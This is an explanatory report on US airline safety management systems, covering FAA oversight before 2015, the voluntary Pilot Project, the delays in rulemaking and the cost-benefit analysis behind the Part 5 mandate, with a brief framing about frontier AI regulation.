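# Voluntary safety management systems at US airlines before the FAA's 2015 mandate

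## What is a safety management system, and how were airlines overseen before it?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide set of processes for finding hazards, judging and controlling their risk, checking that the controls work, and training and informing staff. US airlines began to build them in 2007, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, opened a voluntary project for them. In early 2014, 77 of the country's 83 commercial carriers were at some stage of building one, according to *Aviation Safety* (2014), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In January 2015 the FAA issued a regulation, 14 CFR Part 5, requiring airlines to have an SMS by March 2018.

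Regulators of other technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), face a similar choice about when to turn voluntary safety practices into law. Knowing how airlines were overseen before the voluntary years makes it easier to judge what those years changed.

### Inspection against the rules

US law makes the airline responsible for operating safely. The FAA writes the rules and checks that airlines follow them. Most of the operating rules for scheduled airlines and large charter and cargo operators are in Part 121 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so these companies are called "Part 121 carriers". Of the 90 such carriers in January 2012, a third had ten or fewer aeroplanes and a tenth had more than 270, according to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015),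 the final rule that created Part 5.

An airline needs an operating certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA issues one after finding that the airline's manuals, aircraft, facilities and personnel meet federal standards, then relies mainly on inspections to check that the airline still meets them. The field staff responsible for an airline form its certificate management office or team. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) reports that each airline had principal inspectors for avionics, maintenance and operations near its main base, and that other inspectors in 109 field offices checked smaller airlines' aircraft that landed in their area.

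From 1985, the FAA oversaw airlines mainly through a yearly list of inspections. A committee of FAA programme managers set a minimum number for each airline, and local inspectors added others based on what they knew about the company. An inspector might examine an aircraft parked at the gate, watch mechanics at work or ride along on a scheduled flight, and then record the findings in a national database. In each inspection, the inspector checked whether the airline was complying with a specific requirement.

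This method could catch a missing logbook entry or an expired part, but it worked less well for finding what was likely to go wrong next. In reviews during the 1990s, GAO found that routine inspections were missing serious safety problems, that some critical inspections never took place, and that the FAA often failed to make sure airlines fixed the problems its inspectors found. The FAA also had no method for estimating which risks most deserved its inspectors' limited time.

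After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, an FAA task force recommended a more systematic approach to oversight. In 1998 the agency introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) at the ten largest passenger airlines. Inspectors using ATOS treated an airline as a set of interacting systems, such as maintenance, crew training and flight operations. They checked whether each system's design would keep the airline within the rules, and then whether the airline ran the system as designed and got the intended result.

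The FAA was slow to roll out ATOS. By September 2005 it covered 16 airlines, and 99 smaller passenger airlines were still outside it. For the smaller airlines, the FAA had added a programme in 2002 in which teams of inspectors met to choose extra inspections according to risk. Yet 77 percent of the required inspections at the 25 largest of these airlines still came from the fixed list. GAO attributed this to FAA guidance, which required inspectors to finish the fixed list by the end of the fiscal year but let them carry risk-based inspections over to the next one. The FAA eventually extended ATOS to every Part 121 carrier.

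### Four components and an accountable executive

ATOS brought risk analysis into airline oversight, but FAA inspectors did the analysis. An SMS gives that work to the airline, which has far more people and data close to the operation.

The rarity of accidents was another reason to want a new approach, one that looked for warning signs before a crash. From 2002 through 2004, US commercial aviation had less than one fatal accident per five million flights. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2010) points out that as accidents become rarer, investigators have less to learn from, and the small events that might precede an accident matter more.

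Part 5 divides an SMS into four components. The first is a written safety policy, in which the airline sets safety objectives, commits to providing the resources to meet them, explains how employees should report hazards, and defines the behaviour that will lead to discipline. The airline must also state which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

Safety risk management is the design part of a safety management system. The airline analyses a system, identifies its hazards, rates their risk, and develops controls where the risk is too high. It must do this when it introduces or revises a system, develops an operational procedure, or finds through its own monitoring a new hazard or a control that does not work. New routes, a new aircraft type or a change in flight-planning software would all require this process.

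Safety assurance is the monitoring part. The airline audits its operations, investigates incidents, watches for changes in its environment and runs a confidential system through which employees can report problems and propose solutions. It then analyses this information to learn whether its controls are working and whether it has missed any hazards.

Safety promotion covers training and communication. Part 5 requires the airline, among other things, to explain to employees why it has taken a safety action and why it has introduced or changed a procedure.

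The accountable executive oversees all four components. This is a single identifiable person who has final authority over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for their safety. The executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance, and directs action when it falls short. Other managers can run the SMS from day to day, but they must report regularly to the executive. The executive's control of the budget matters because a safety department that finds a problem may not have the authority to pay for the fix.

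The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2015), the guidance published with the rule, explains that Part 5 defines what an airline must accomplish but not how. A large airline may have custom software and safety committees in every division, while a very small one may manage with a spreadsheet and a director of safety.

### One hazard, from report to remedy

An example makes the two middle components easier to understand. In the final rule, the FAA described an airline that learns from employee reports or an internal audit that its procedures for loading data into the flight management computer are confusing. This onboard computer holds the planned route and helps guide the aircraft along it. The FAA also gave the likely outcome, which is a change to the procedures or to training and checking. The steps in between come from Part 5 and its guidance, but the operational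 details and all the scores below are invented.

Suppose several pilots report that they nearly entered the wrong departure route. In safety assurance, an analyst compares the reports with audit results and sees a pattern. The airline then has to find the cause. If the procedure is sound but crews are skipping steps, the airline corrects the behaviour, perhaps by retraining. If crews follow the procedure and still make mistakes, the procedure is an ineffective control, and the airline sends the case to safety risk management.

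The airline first analyses the system: the purpose of the data-loading task, the conditions in which pilots do it, its steps, and the people and equipment it needs. It might find that pilots enter the route while handling late changes from dispatch, and that two checklist steps have nearly the same wording. Part 5 defines a hazard as a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident. The hazard here is the confusing procedure, and a wrong route in the computer is one of its possible effects.

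The airline then rates the risk. Part 5 defines risk as a composite of the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect, but it doesn't prescribe a scale or threshold. Each airline must define its own process for deciding what risk is acceptable. For example, an airline might score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiply them, and accept any risk that scores 6 or less.

| Procedure (all scores invented) | Severity | Likelihood | Risk score | Acceptable? |
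|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checklist | 4 | 3 | 12 | No |
| Rewritten checklist | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Rewritten checklist plus an independent check by the second pilot | 4 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

Severity stays at 4 throughout because the controls make a wrong route less likely to slip past both pilots, but no less dangerous if it does. The airline must make this evaluation before it puts the controls into use, and a manager with the authority to accept the remaining risk must decide whether to do so. As part of safety promotion, the airline then trains pilots on the new checklist and explains why it changed.

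The airline then goes back to monitoring, paying particular attention to the new procedure. If reports of wrong entries continue, the likelihood score of 1 was too low, and the airline puts the hazard through risk management again. The FAA advises airlines to expect monitoring to reveal things the original analysis left out. The airline must keep the risk management records for as long as the control remains relevant and the monitoring records for at least five years, so that others can examine them.

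A numerical score can make a risk assessment look more exact than it is, because somebody still has to estimate how often a tired crew will misread a checklist. But the process ensures that the estimate is written down, that a manager is responsible for it, and that later data can show it to be wrong.

### What airlines already had

Few of the ingredients were new in 2007. Many airlines already collected safety information through three voluntary programmes, which GAO reviewed in 2010.

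The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which dates from 1997, collects reports from employees. A pilot or mechanic describes an event, often one involving their own mistake, and a committee with members from the FAA, the airline and the employee group decides whether to accept the report and how to respond. The FAA and the airline agree not to punish the reporter if the report is prompt, the violation was unintentional and involved no crime, drugs or alcohol, and the FAA did not already know about it. An employee who doesn't report a violation risks punishment if it is discovered later. FAA officials told GAO that 95 percent of the time, programmes like this gather information that would otherwise remain unknown. About two-thirds of Part 121 carriers had some form of ASAP by the time of the final rule.

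The programme depends on trust. Between 2006 and 2008, four large airlines and their pilot unions suspended their ASAPs, partly because pilots feared discipline over what they had reported. All four had restarted the programmes or were restarting them by June 2009.

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), begun in 1995, gathers data from the aircraft, so it does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to speak. Recording equipment tracks more than a thousand parameters on each flight, and analysts look for patterns such as landing approaches flown too fast or too high. The data can show an odd manoeuvre but may not explain why the crew made it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told GAO that in numerous serious cases FOQA had not revealed the underlying problem. Cost deterred smaller airlines, and only 11 of 65 had approved programmes. They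 estimated that equipping a new aircraft would cost $12,000 on average and retrofitting an older model up to $35,000.

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which began in 1990, an airline reports its own violations to the FAA, which forgoes enforcement if the airline meets set conditions. Through the program, the FAA learned of violations its inspectors had not found, and airlines had a reason to look for them, but the program could be misused, as a case at Southwest Airlines showed.

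An airline could have all three programmes and still lack an SMS. ASAP might reveal the confusing checklist and FOQA might show aircraft turning the wrong way after take-off, but neither programme on its own required the airline to combine the two findings, rate the risk against a stated threshold, test a remedy in advance and have a named manager accept the remaining risk. Voluntary disclosure covers violations, and a confusing procedure may not violate any rule. ATOS could lead an FAA inspector to the weakness, but it did not require the airline to have its own method for finding the next one. An SMS required such a method and linked the separate sources of information to a decision.

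The FAA let airlines build on their existing programmes. An ASAP can serve as the employee reporting system that Part 5 requires, although a simpler confidential system is also acceptable. FOQA remained optional, even though the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global aviation standards, requires airlines to analyse flight data from their heavier aeroplanes. The FAA judged the cost too high for many smaller carriers and chose to declare a formal difference from the international standard.

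### What the inspector looks for now

GAO described in 2014 how an SMS changes an inspector's job. Under the older approach, inspectors reviewed an airline's actions to see whether they complied with regulations. Under an SMS, the airline analyzes its own risks, and inspectors evaluate whether it is actually using its risk management processes. They still carry out traditional compliance inspections as necessary.

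The flight management computer example shows how different these jobs are. An inspector riding in the cockpit could confirm that the manual contained a data-loading procedure and that the crew followed it. But if the crew followed a confusing procedure exactly, the inspector would have nothing to write up from that flight. An inspector reviewing the SMS would instead check the records to see whether the pilots' reports reached an analyst, whether the airline treated the problem as a faulty procedure or just sent everyone back to training, who accepted the remaining risk, and whether anyone checked afterwards that the new checklist worked.

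Answering these questions takes more judgement than working through a checklist of regulations. Several trade associations asked the FAA to define an "acceptable level of safety" because they feared that individual inspectors would otherwise supply their own definitions. The agency answered that airlines should take the existing regulatory minimums as their baseline. But an inspector cannot use those minimums to judge whether the invented airline above was right to set its threshold at 6 rather than 8.

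According to the FAA's *Flight Standards Service Oversight* (2012), an internal policy order, as an airline's SMS matured, inspectors would spend less time directly examining its products and services and more time assessing the SMS. They would still watch flights and repairs, but now partly to verify the results of the airline's own monitoring.

Part 5 did not relax the older rules. It requires that an airline's SMS ensure compliance with them, and inspectors kept their enforcement powers. An airline cannot break a maintenance rule because it judges the risk acceptable. The current inspector guidance, the FAA's *Safety Management System* (2026), forbids airlines to substitute their own risk acceptance decisions for compliance, to use an SMS to get around the formal process for exemptions, or to delay a required correction until they have completed their SMS process. The FAA explains this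 at length and repeats it in a note directly below, which suggests that some airlines have argued otherwise.

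## Why did safety management systems stay voluntary at US airlines until 2015?

Safety management systems stayed voluntary because the FAA was slow to start and finish writing a rule. The agency had not formally started rulemaking when an international deadline passed in January 2009. Congress then ordered a rule by July 2012, and the FAA missed that date by almost two and a half years. Meanwhile, the agency ran a voluntary trial, the Pilot Project, and learned from it, but the trial does not explain most of the wait after 2010.

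### The international deadline

In March 2006, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended Annex 6, its standards for operating aircraft. Member states agreed to start requiring safety management systems at their airlines by January 1, 2009. ICAO does not regulate airlines itself, so each country has to write the standard into its own rules.

In *Safety Management System Concept*, a paper for a 2006 ICAO conference, US officials announced that the FAA had completed an SMS standard and intended to impose it on the organisations it oversees, including aircraft operators. However, the FAA's guidance to airlines in June, *Introduction to Safety Management Systems for Air Operators* (2006), encouraged them to build an SMS but said that doing so was voluntary.

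In January 2007, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require, rather than just encourage, an SMS at every Part 121 carrier, but the board cannot make rules and the FAA did not have to comply. The recommendation followed the board's investigation of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701, which crashed in a residential area in Missouri on October 14, 2004. Two pilots were repositioning the aircraft from Little Rock to Minneapolis when they stalled it at high altitude and both engines flamed out. The board found that the pilots had intentionally departed from standard procedures, but it also held airlines responsible for discipline in their cockpits.

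The FAA began the Pilot Project that year but did not begin rulemaking. On December 15, 2008, two weeks before the ICAO deadline, it filed a "difference", a country's formal notice that it does not meet a standard. The FAA (2010) later said it filed because it "had not formally initiated rulemaking". The FAA's *Safety Management Systems Update* (2010), a notice to its own staff, explains more fully that US rulemaking takes longer because it requires thorough analysis and input from the people affected. That is true, but the FAA had known the deadline for almost three years and did not set up an advisory committee on the rule until the month after it.

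Missing the deadline had few consequences for US airlines. Other countries may decide for themselves whether to accept a difference from the international standard, so in principle they could have turned American aircraft away. But the FAA obtained assurances that neither Canada nor the European Aviation Safety Agency and its member states intended to restrict flights over the SMS standard. It also looked into reports that foreign authorities had refused entry to US operators for lacking an approved SMS, and found that the problem was instead a missing flight data analysis programme, mainly on large business jets. The safety board also accepted the FAA's progress. In *Safety Management Systems Presentation*, a set of 2009 slides from the board's Office of Aviation Safety, staff noted that the FAA was working on a rule and classed the FAA's response as acceptable.

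### A committee in favour, with conditions

The FAA created the advisory committee on February 12, 2009. In the charter, *Safety Management System (SMS) Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2009), the agency explained that it wanted as much industry input as possible at the earliest stage. Airlines, manufacturers, repair stations and other aviation businesses could have seats, and the committee had three chairs from industry. The members were to advise the FAA on a rule and its accompanying guidance, though the agency had not yet committed to issuing a rule.

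In July the FAA asked the public the same questions through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments that an agency can issue before drafting a rule. The notice, in the Federal Register (2009), raised the possibility of requiring an SMS at charter operators, repair stations, flight schools and aircraft manufacturers as well as airlines. Of the 89 comments the FAA received, only seven came from Part 121 carriers. All seven carriers already had an SMS or parts of one, and six reported good results. These airlines had chosen both to try an SMS and to comment, so their experience may not have been typical.

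On March 31, 2010, the committee advised the FAA to issue SMS regulations, provided that the agency met several conditions. Of these, it pressed hardest for legal protection of safety information. An SMS produces written records of what an airline thinks might go wrong, and the committee feared that litigants, people filing freedom of information requests or the FAA's own enforcement staff would use them. It wanted Congress to prohibit such use by law before any SMS rule took effect. It also wanted the requirements to match ICAO's framework, so that foreign authorities would accept an American SMS, and to leave room for the safety programmes companies already had.

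The committee also recommended bringing in different parts of the industry in stages, so that companies and the FAA would have time to learn how to implement an SMS before each sector's rule arrived. But this was mostly an argument for making manufacturers wait. By the spring of 2010, the industry's representatives thought airlines could go first. The committee put airlines in the first rulemaking because they had the greatest exposure to operational risk and, thanks partly to the Pilot Project, the most experience. Airlines would then have three years to build their systems, reaching a new stage every 12 months.

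### Congress sets a date

Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on the day the committee's charter took effect. The crash drew attention to pilot training, hiring and qualifications, and to differences in safety standards between airlines. In response, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which became law on August 1, 2010. Most of the Act concerns pilots, but Section 215 ordered the FAA to require an SMS at all Part 121 carriers. The agency had 90 days to propose a rule and 24 months to finish it.

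The FAA issued its proposal one day before the first deadline. *Rulemaking Activities*, the agency's web page on its SMS rules, lists the issue date as October 29, 2010. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on November 5 and covered only Part 121 carriers. In *Safety Management System; Withdrawal* (2011), the FAA withdrew its broader 2009 notice and left open whether it would later write rules for other businesses.

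Then progress slowed. The dates below come mostly from the timeline that GAO compiled in June 2014.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 7, 2011 | Public comment period on the proposal closes |
| April 12, 2012 | Office of the Secretary of Transportation begins its review |
| July 30, 2012 | Deadline set by Congress passes |
| March 5, 2013 | Draft goes back to the FAA |
| June 27, 2013 | FAA resubmits the draft to the Secretary's office |
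| May 20, 2014 | Draft goes to the White House Office of Management and Budget |
| January 8, 2015 | Final rule appears in the Federal Register |

The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the Secretary's office had to review the draft before the White House did. The department's review began 13 months after comments closed, which left less than four months before the deadline for both reviews. The Secretary's office reviewed the draft twice, taking about 11 months each time. FAA officials told GAO that they missed the deadline because of this long review and the complexity of the benefit-cost analysis.

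The SMS rule was further from completion than outsiders thought. *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act, but Challenges Remain*, an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General from the end of January 2013, describes the FAA as having nearly completed its work on the rule, but five weeks later the draft was back at the agency.

The same audit suggests the SMS delay was fairly ordinary. The FAA was also late with the Act's rules on pilot qualifications, training and mentoring. The auditors blamed the general demands of rulemaking, including public comment, economic analysis and industry opposition. Opposition probably mattered less for the SMS rule than for the others. Small airlines worried that an SMS would cost too much, and several trade groups wanted more time to comply, but the industry committee had supported regulation and the FAA eventually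 adopted its proposal with minor changes. The economic analysis was harder to settle.

### Pricing accidents that an SMS might prevent

Under presidential executive orders, a federal agency must determine that a regulation's benefits justify its costs before adopting it. Congress had already required an SMS rule, so the FAA could not drop it even if the estimated benefits did not justify the costs. The agency still had to estimate both and get the analysis through review.

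The FAA reviewed past accidents, judged which ones an SMS could have helped to prevent, and estimated the value of avoiding similar accidents in the future. For the proposal, its accident investigation office identified 172 such accidents at Part 121 carriers in fiscal years 2001 to 2010. The FAA described two of them in detail.

In January 2003, Air Midwest flight 5481 crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 21 people. Mechanics had incorrectly set up the controls for its elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. They worked for a subcontractor at a repair facility that the FAA had not certificated. The FAA reasoned that an SMS would have required a formal risk analysis of the airline's plan to send its maintenance there. Managers would have noticed the missing certificate, the complicated contracting arrangements, and the shortage of experienced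 airline staff with authority to supervise the work. They could then have hired a certificated repair station or posted more of their own people at the site.

The other example was Comair flight 5191, whose pilots took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. The runway was too short, and 49 people died. The FAA supposed that cockpit audits and employee reports would have shown that crews were neglecting procedures. The airline might then have added more training and a checklist step for confirming the runway.

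The Air Midwest argument is fairly convincing, because safety risk management is meant for changes like the decision to outsource maintenance. The Comair argument is weaker. According to the FAA, the captain had cut short the taxi briefing and the pilots had chatted about unrelated things when they should have been following procedure. A crew that skips existing steps may also skip a new one. An SMS might have uncovered the bad habits at Comair before the crash, but nobody can say how likely that was or whether the airline's response would have worked.

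FAA officials admitted to GAO that such judgements were complex and somewhat subjective. The FAA also had to avoid double counting. If airlines or regulators had already done something else to make an accident less likely, the agency could credit an SMS with only part of the value of preventing it. The FAA was also preparing a separate SMS rule for airports, and it had to divide the benefit between the two systems where both might have helped. An airport trade group reviewed 53 of the 89 accidents in the airport analysis and concluded that 37 had little or no connection with anything an airport might do under its SMS.

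After the public comments, the FAA reduced its list of airline accidents from 172 to 123 and revised its estimates. The earlier figures in the table come from the FAA's 2010 proposal, *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders*, and the later ones come from the final rule. Both sets are present values, meaning that the FAA counted a dollar in a later year as worth less than a dollar today. The final rule used a discount rate of 7 percent a year.

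| | Proposal, 2010 | Final rule, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents an SMS might have mitigated | 172 | 123 |
| Benefits (present value) | $500.8 million | $104.9 million to $241.9 million |
| Costs (present value) | $375.5 million | $135.1 million |

The fall in the dollar figures probably exaggerates how far the FAA changed its mind, because comparing the proposal's totals with its present values suggests that the proposal covered more than the ten years used in the final rule. But the conclusion did become less certain. The proposal estimated a net benefit of about $125 million, while the final rule's estimate ranged from a net loss of about $30 million to a net benefit of about $107 million.

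Even this range overstates the rule's net benefit, because it leaves out what the FAA calls mitigation costs, which the agency said it had not estimated. These are the costs of fixing the hazards an airline finds, which may require new equipment, extra staff or a more expensive contractor. The benefits in the table depend on airlines making such fixes, but the costs cover only setting up and running the SMS. The FAA's most favourable estimate of the net benefit averages about $1.2 million for each of the 90 airlines at the time. If the average airline spent more than that on fixes over the ten years, in present value, the rule would cost more than it saved even under that estimate.

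The estimate also depends heavily on one or two rare events. The FAA valued each life saved at $8.9 million, which puts the 49 deaths at Lexington at about $436 million and the 21 deaths at Charlotte at about $187 million. Its estimate of the rule's benefits over ten years, before discounting, ranged from $205 million to $472.3 million. The rule would therefore roughly pay for itself if it prevented one crash of a small airliner in a decade, and whether it would do so was a matter of judgement. This doesn't show that an SMS is ineffective, because almost any new safety measure is hard to justify from the accident record when fatal accidents are this rare. The industry committee had also been unable to quantify the benefits or the costs.

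### How much of the wait was preparation?

The FAA intended the Pilot Project as preparation. In the final rule, it said the project was meant to develop ways to implement and oversee an SMS and to give operators and the agency some experience. According to GAO, the FAA also intended its SMS trials to guide its rulemaking. Participants took about a year on average to complete an implementation plan, and their plans typically showed a full SMS in place within three years. The FAA cited both findings when it defended the timetable in the final rule.

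However, the three-year period was already in the proposal of November 2010. The FAA had enough experience by then to draft a complete rule. The final rule differed little from that draft, which suggests that the FAA did not need several more years of trials to decide what to require.

The Pilot Project also had no end date. The FAA ran its SMS trials for airports and manufacturers for fixed periods, but officials told GAO that the airline trial would end after the final rule came out. Any delay to the rule therefore extended the voluntary phase, even if participants had nothing left to learn. The FAA appears to have spent 2007 to 2010 preparing, although it could have begun drafting sooner. Congress had allowed the next two years for rulemaking, so the almost two and a half years after July 2012 were delay.

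Still, airlines benefited from the long wait between the proposal and the final rule. In February 2012, Congress gave the FAA a basis for withholding SMS information that airlines submit voluntarily, as the committee had wanted before any rule took effect. The protection was narrower than the committee had requested, since it did not necessarily keep documents out of civil lawsuits. More airlines also gained experience with SMS before it became mandatory. The Pilot Project grew from 26 Part 121 carriers when the FAA published its proposal to 80 of 84 by January 2013.

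### When could airlines see the mandate coming?

In 2006, ICAO adopted its SMS standard and the FAA announced that it intended to impose a mandate, so airlines that followed international meetings had reason to expect one. They could not be sure, because the FAA had kept flight data analysis voluntary despite ICAO's 2005 requirement. The FAA was also careful to say in its published notices on SMS that it was only considering a rule.

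By the summer of 2009 a rule was likely, and people well outside the advisory committee expected one. *Safety Bureaucrats*, a hostile column in the trade publication AviationPros, complained that the FAA had published an advance notice "that we all know is the prelude" to a requirement. The column blamed ICAO for starting the effort and the FAA for going along.

Congress ordered the rule in August 2010, and from then on there was no real doubt that it was coming. Airlines did not know the final wording, and after the 2012 deadline passed they did not know the date either. An airline that started work on an SMS in 2011 could still have waited, but it was preparing for a legal requirement. Judging by the participation figures, about two-thirds of the airlines in the Pilot Project in January 2013 had joined after the FAA proposed the rule.

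*FAA Final Rule Requires Safety Management System for Airlines* (2015), the Department of Transportation's press release announcing the rule, quotes the head of the main airline trade association as saying that its members had adopted SMS "long before it became a rule". Many airlines had, but the order from Congress was more than four years old by then. The airlines that can claim credit for starting without that order are mostly the 26 that were in the project by the autumn of 2010.

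## How did the FAA's pilot project work?

The Pilot Project took volunteer airlines through four levels, from writing a plan to showing that a finished SMS worked. FAA officials met each airline to check whether it had completed a level. Airlines set their own timetables and could stop without a legal penalty. By March 2014 nearly all airlines had joined, but only nine had reached the last level.

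The FAA's Flight Standards Service, which oversees airlines, launched the project in 2007. Charter operators, flight schools and repair stations could also join, though airlines joined at a much higher rate.

### The standard airlines worked to

Participants followed an advisory circular, a document in which the FAA recommends a practice but does not require it. The FAA published the original, Advisory Circular 120-92, in June 2006 to introduce SMS to a wide audience, including airlines, air taxi firms, corporate flight departments and pilot schools. The FAA replaced it with a revision, 120-92A, on August 12, 2010, eleven days after Congress ordered an SMS rule for airlines.

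The revision follows the SMS framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 12 elements, such as hazard identification, the management of change and safety training. The FAA expanded the framework into a 26-page appendix describing what an SMS should do. As far as possible, each numbered statement contains a single expectation, so that an auditor can check it off. The auditor might be an airline employee, an FAA inspector or an outside consultant.

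For each part of the system, the appendix gives an intended outcome and the features that should produce it. For employee reporting, for example, the outcome is that staff report hazards and propose solutions, and the main feature is a channel they can use without fear of reprisal.

Airlines could choose whether to build an SMS, but the FAA regarded the full list of expectations as the minimum for any organisation that did. Each organisation could decide how to meet them, as it later could under Part 5, because the same list had to suit both a national airline and a business with one pilot.

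### Level one: finding the gaps and making a plan

This example follows a fictional regional airline with 40 aircraft that joins the project in early 2011. Its problems are also invented, but the steps come from FAA guidance and from GAO's 2014 description of the four levels.

Airlines volunteered for the pilot project. (The FAA ran a separate trial for aircraft manufacturers in which it picked the participants.) The airline's top management then committed to providing the resources for an SMS throughout the company. This commitment had to come from the top because the work involved every operating department, and a director of safety cannot usually give orders to all of them. The circular suggests analysing flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin safety, ground handling, cargo and training.

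Next comes the gap analysis. The airline goes through the circular's expectations, with the help of a gap analysis tool, and notes which ones it already meets. Some are easy. Federal rules already require airlines to monitor how well their maintenance programmes work, so the airline can simply point to that monitoring. Other expectations expose a gap:

- Pilots can report hazards through the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program, but baggage handlers have no equivalent. The FAA accepts such a programme as the reporting part of an SMS only if it covers the whole organisation.
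- The flight training department evaluates itself. The circular calls for evaluators who do not work under the department's control.
- The airline has no written method for rating the risk of a change before making it.

The airline turns these findings into an implementation plan. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), a notice for inspectors reviewing plans under the later rule, shows roughly what such a plan contains. For each requirement, the airline either cites a document showing that it already complies or describes what it will do, who is responsible and when they expect to finish. The entry for baggage handlers might make the head of ground operations responsible for opening a reporting channel by March 2012.

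The airline completes level one once the FAA has reviewed and validated its plan. At the average pace of about a year for this level, this airline would reach level two in early 2012, with most of its SMS still to build.

### Levels two to four: from known problems to planned changes

At level two, which the FAA called "reactive", the airline builds basic versions of safety risk management and safety assurance. It needs a way to collect and analyse safety information, and a system for tracking risk controls and corrective actions. In the earlier example of pilots reporting a confusing data-loading checklist, the airline must now be able to analyse the reports, correct the problem and track the work. The process is reactive because it deals with hazards that have already appeared in the airline's operations.

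At level three, "proactive", the airline must look for hazards and design controls for them before it introduces a new system, procedure or change. An airline already at this level would have checked the data-loading checklist for confusing steps before any pilot used it.

Safety risk management takes a lot of analysis if an airline applies it to every small change. In 2012 GAO reported that FAA officials had helped airlines work out when they needed to do and document it, and how to adapt the process for day-to-day changes.

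To complete level three, the airline must document and demonstrate every required component and have it in operation. It has then carried out its implementation plan.

At level four, "continuous improvement", the processes are in place and someone has verified that they perform well and have the intended effect. The invented airline might show that reports of wrong routes fell after the checklist changed, and that it would notice if they rose again. An airline is supposed to stay at level four for as long as it exists.

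It is unclear how strict the level-four check was. GAO found in 2012 that the FAA had not yet identified ways to measure safety results under an SMS, and that people across aviation agreed such measures were hard to develop. An official could confirm that an airline was auditing its controls and acting on the results, but had no agreed measure of how much safer the airline had become.

### Who helped and who checked

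The SMS Program Office, part of Flight Standards, wrote policy and guidance, arranged training and tried to keep FAA practice consistent across the country. By January 2015 it also had a support team that gave briefings and seminars and advised airlines and their inspectors.

The airline's certificate management team took part in the project while continuing its ordinary inspections. In the final rule, the FAA said it expected quick reviews under the mandate partly because many of these teams had seen implementation plans through the Pilot Project.

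Under the mandate, the Program Office reviewed an airline's plan before the local team approved it. Who did what in the voluntary years is less certain. GAO mentions only "FAA officials" who met participants to verify each phase, and Flight Standards officials who worked with airlines to determine their level.

FAA staff commented on draft plans and then decided whether to validate them. This dual role suited a trial meant to teach both sides, but it makes validation weaker evidence than an independent audit would have been.

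Much of the coaching could take place through the Web-Based Application Tool (WBAT), software that the federal government developed and airlines could use for free. It began as a system for employee and incident reports. The FAA later added functions for audits, investigations and evaluations, and a module that led an airline through its gap analysis and implementation plan. The FAA treated the data as the airline's property, but an airline could give the agency permission to read a draft plan online and comment on it. According to the FAA, this greatly sped up reviews.

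About 64 airlines used the WBAT software, and 55 of them used it to build an SMS in the Pilot Project. It mattered most to smaller companies, which would otherwise have had to buy a commercial package or use spreadsheets. When airlines commented on the proposed rule, the FAA promised to keep supporting the basic service.

Participants shared their experiences at meetings and conferences, in focus groups and at InfoShare, which GAO calls the FAA's most significant forum with the aviation industry. InfoShare gave more time to SMS as the project went on. The Program Office also published a monthly newsletter that listed the level each participant had reached, so airlines could see which competitors were ahead and which had stalled. This may have put pressure on slow airlines, although GAO did not examine that.

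For its 2014 report, GAO interviewed 20 organisations from the FAA's various SMS trials. Fourteen were pleased with how the agency had communicated and worked with them, and six thought it could do more. Three wanted the FAA to encourage companies to share lessons through existing forums, and two suggested opening the focus groups to more of the industry, including foreign airlines. Only five of the 20 were airlines, and GAO did not choose them at random, so these numbers are weak evidence of how the typical airline felt.

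### What validation was worth

Validation meant that the FAA had checked a stage of the work and found it complete. The FAA validated the implementation plan after level one, and some or all of the SMS itself at later levels. GAO notes that the FAA did not certify any participant's SMS as complete, even at level four.

Validation did not excuse an airline from any other regulation or guarantee that its system would satisfy the coming rule, Part 5. Delta Air Lines and several industry groups asked the FAA to exempt participants from the rule or give them credit for their progress. The agency refused because it had validated their work against the circular, and Part 5 might differ from it.

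It did differ in places, and in its January 2015 notice the FAA listed the changes for airlines that had followed 120-92A. The table shows four of them.

| Subject | Under 120-92A | Added or changed in Part 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility at the top | "Top management" | A designated accountable executive |
| Employee reports | The safety policy encourages them | The safety policy defines requirements for them |
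| Review of the safety policy | By the organisation | By the accountable executive |
| Accepting risk | Less specific | The airline identifies which levels of management may do it |

Some of these changes are mostly wording, but the requirement for an accountable executive is substantive. An airline could have reached level four with responsibility spread across several senior managers, and would then have had to choose one of them.

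Participants had to compare their systems with Part 5, but they could skip the full analysis wherever the circular and the rule agreed. An airline with a validated plan could submit a shorter document covering only the differences. The local team would still judge the SMS against Part 5 itself and was not bound by the FAA's list of changes.

An airline that stopped making progress in the project stayed at its current level. The FAA had no SMS regulation to enforce, so it could not punish an airline for missing a date in its own plan. An airline that left the project lost the coaching but kept its operating certificate, and FAA inspectors continued to check that it followed the usual rules.

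After Congress ordered a rule in 2010, delaying mostly meant doing the same work later, with less time. Still, two of the 20 organisations that GAO interviewed did not want to go further until they had seen the final requirements, because they feared having to redo the work.

### How many airlines joined, and how far they got

The January 2012 figures below come from the final rule, and GAO supplied those for June 2012 and March 2014.

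| Date | Airlines in the project | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 26 | No comparable figure |
| January 2012 | 72 of about 90 | 17 had validated plans |
| June 2012 | More than 90 percent | 3 had reached level four |
| January 2013 | 80 of 84 | No comparable figure |
| March 2014 | 77 of 83 | 58 at level one or two, 10 at level three, 9 at level four |

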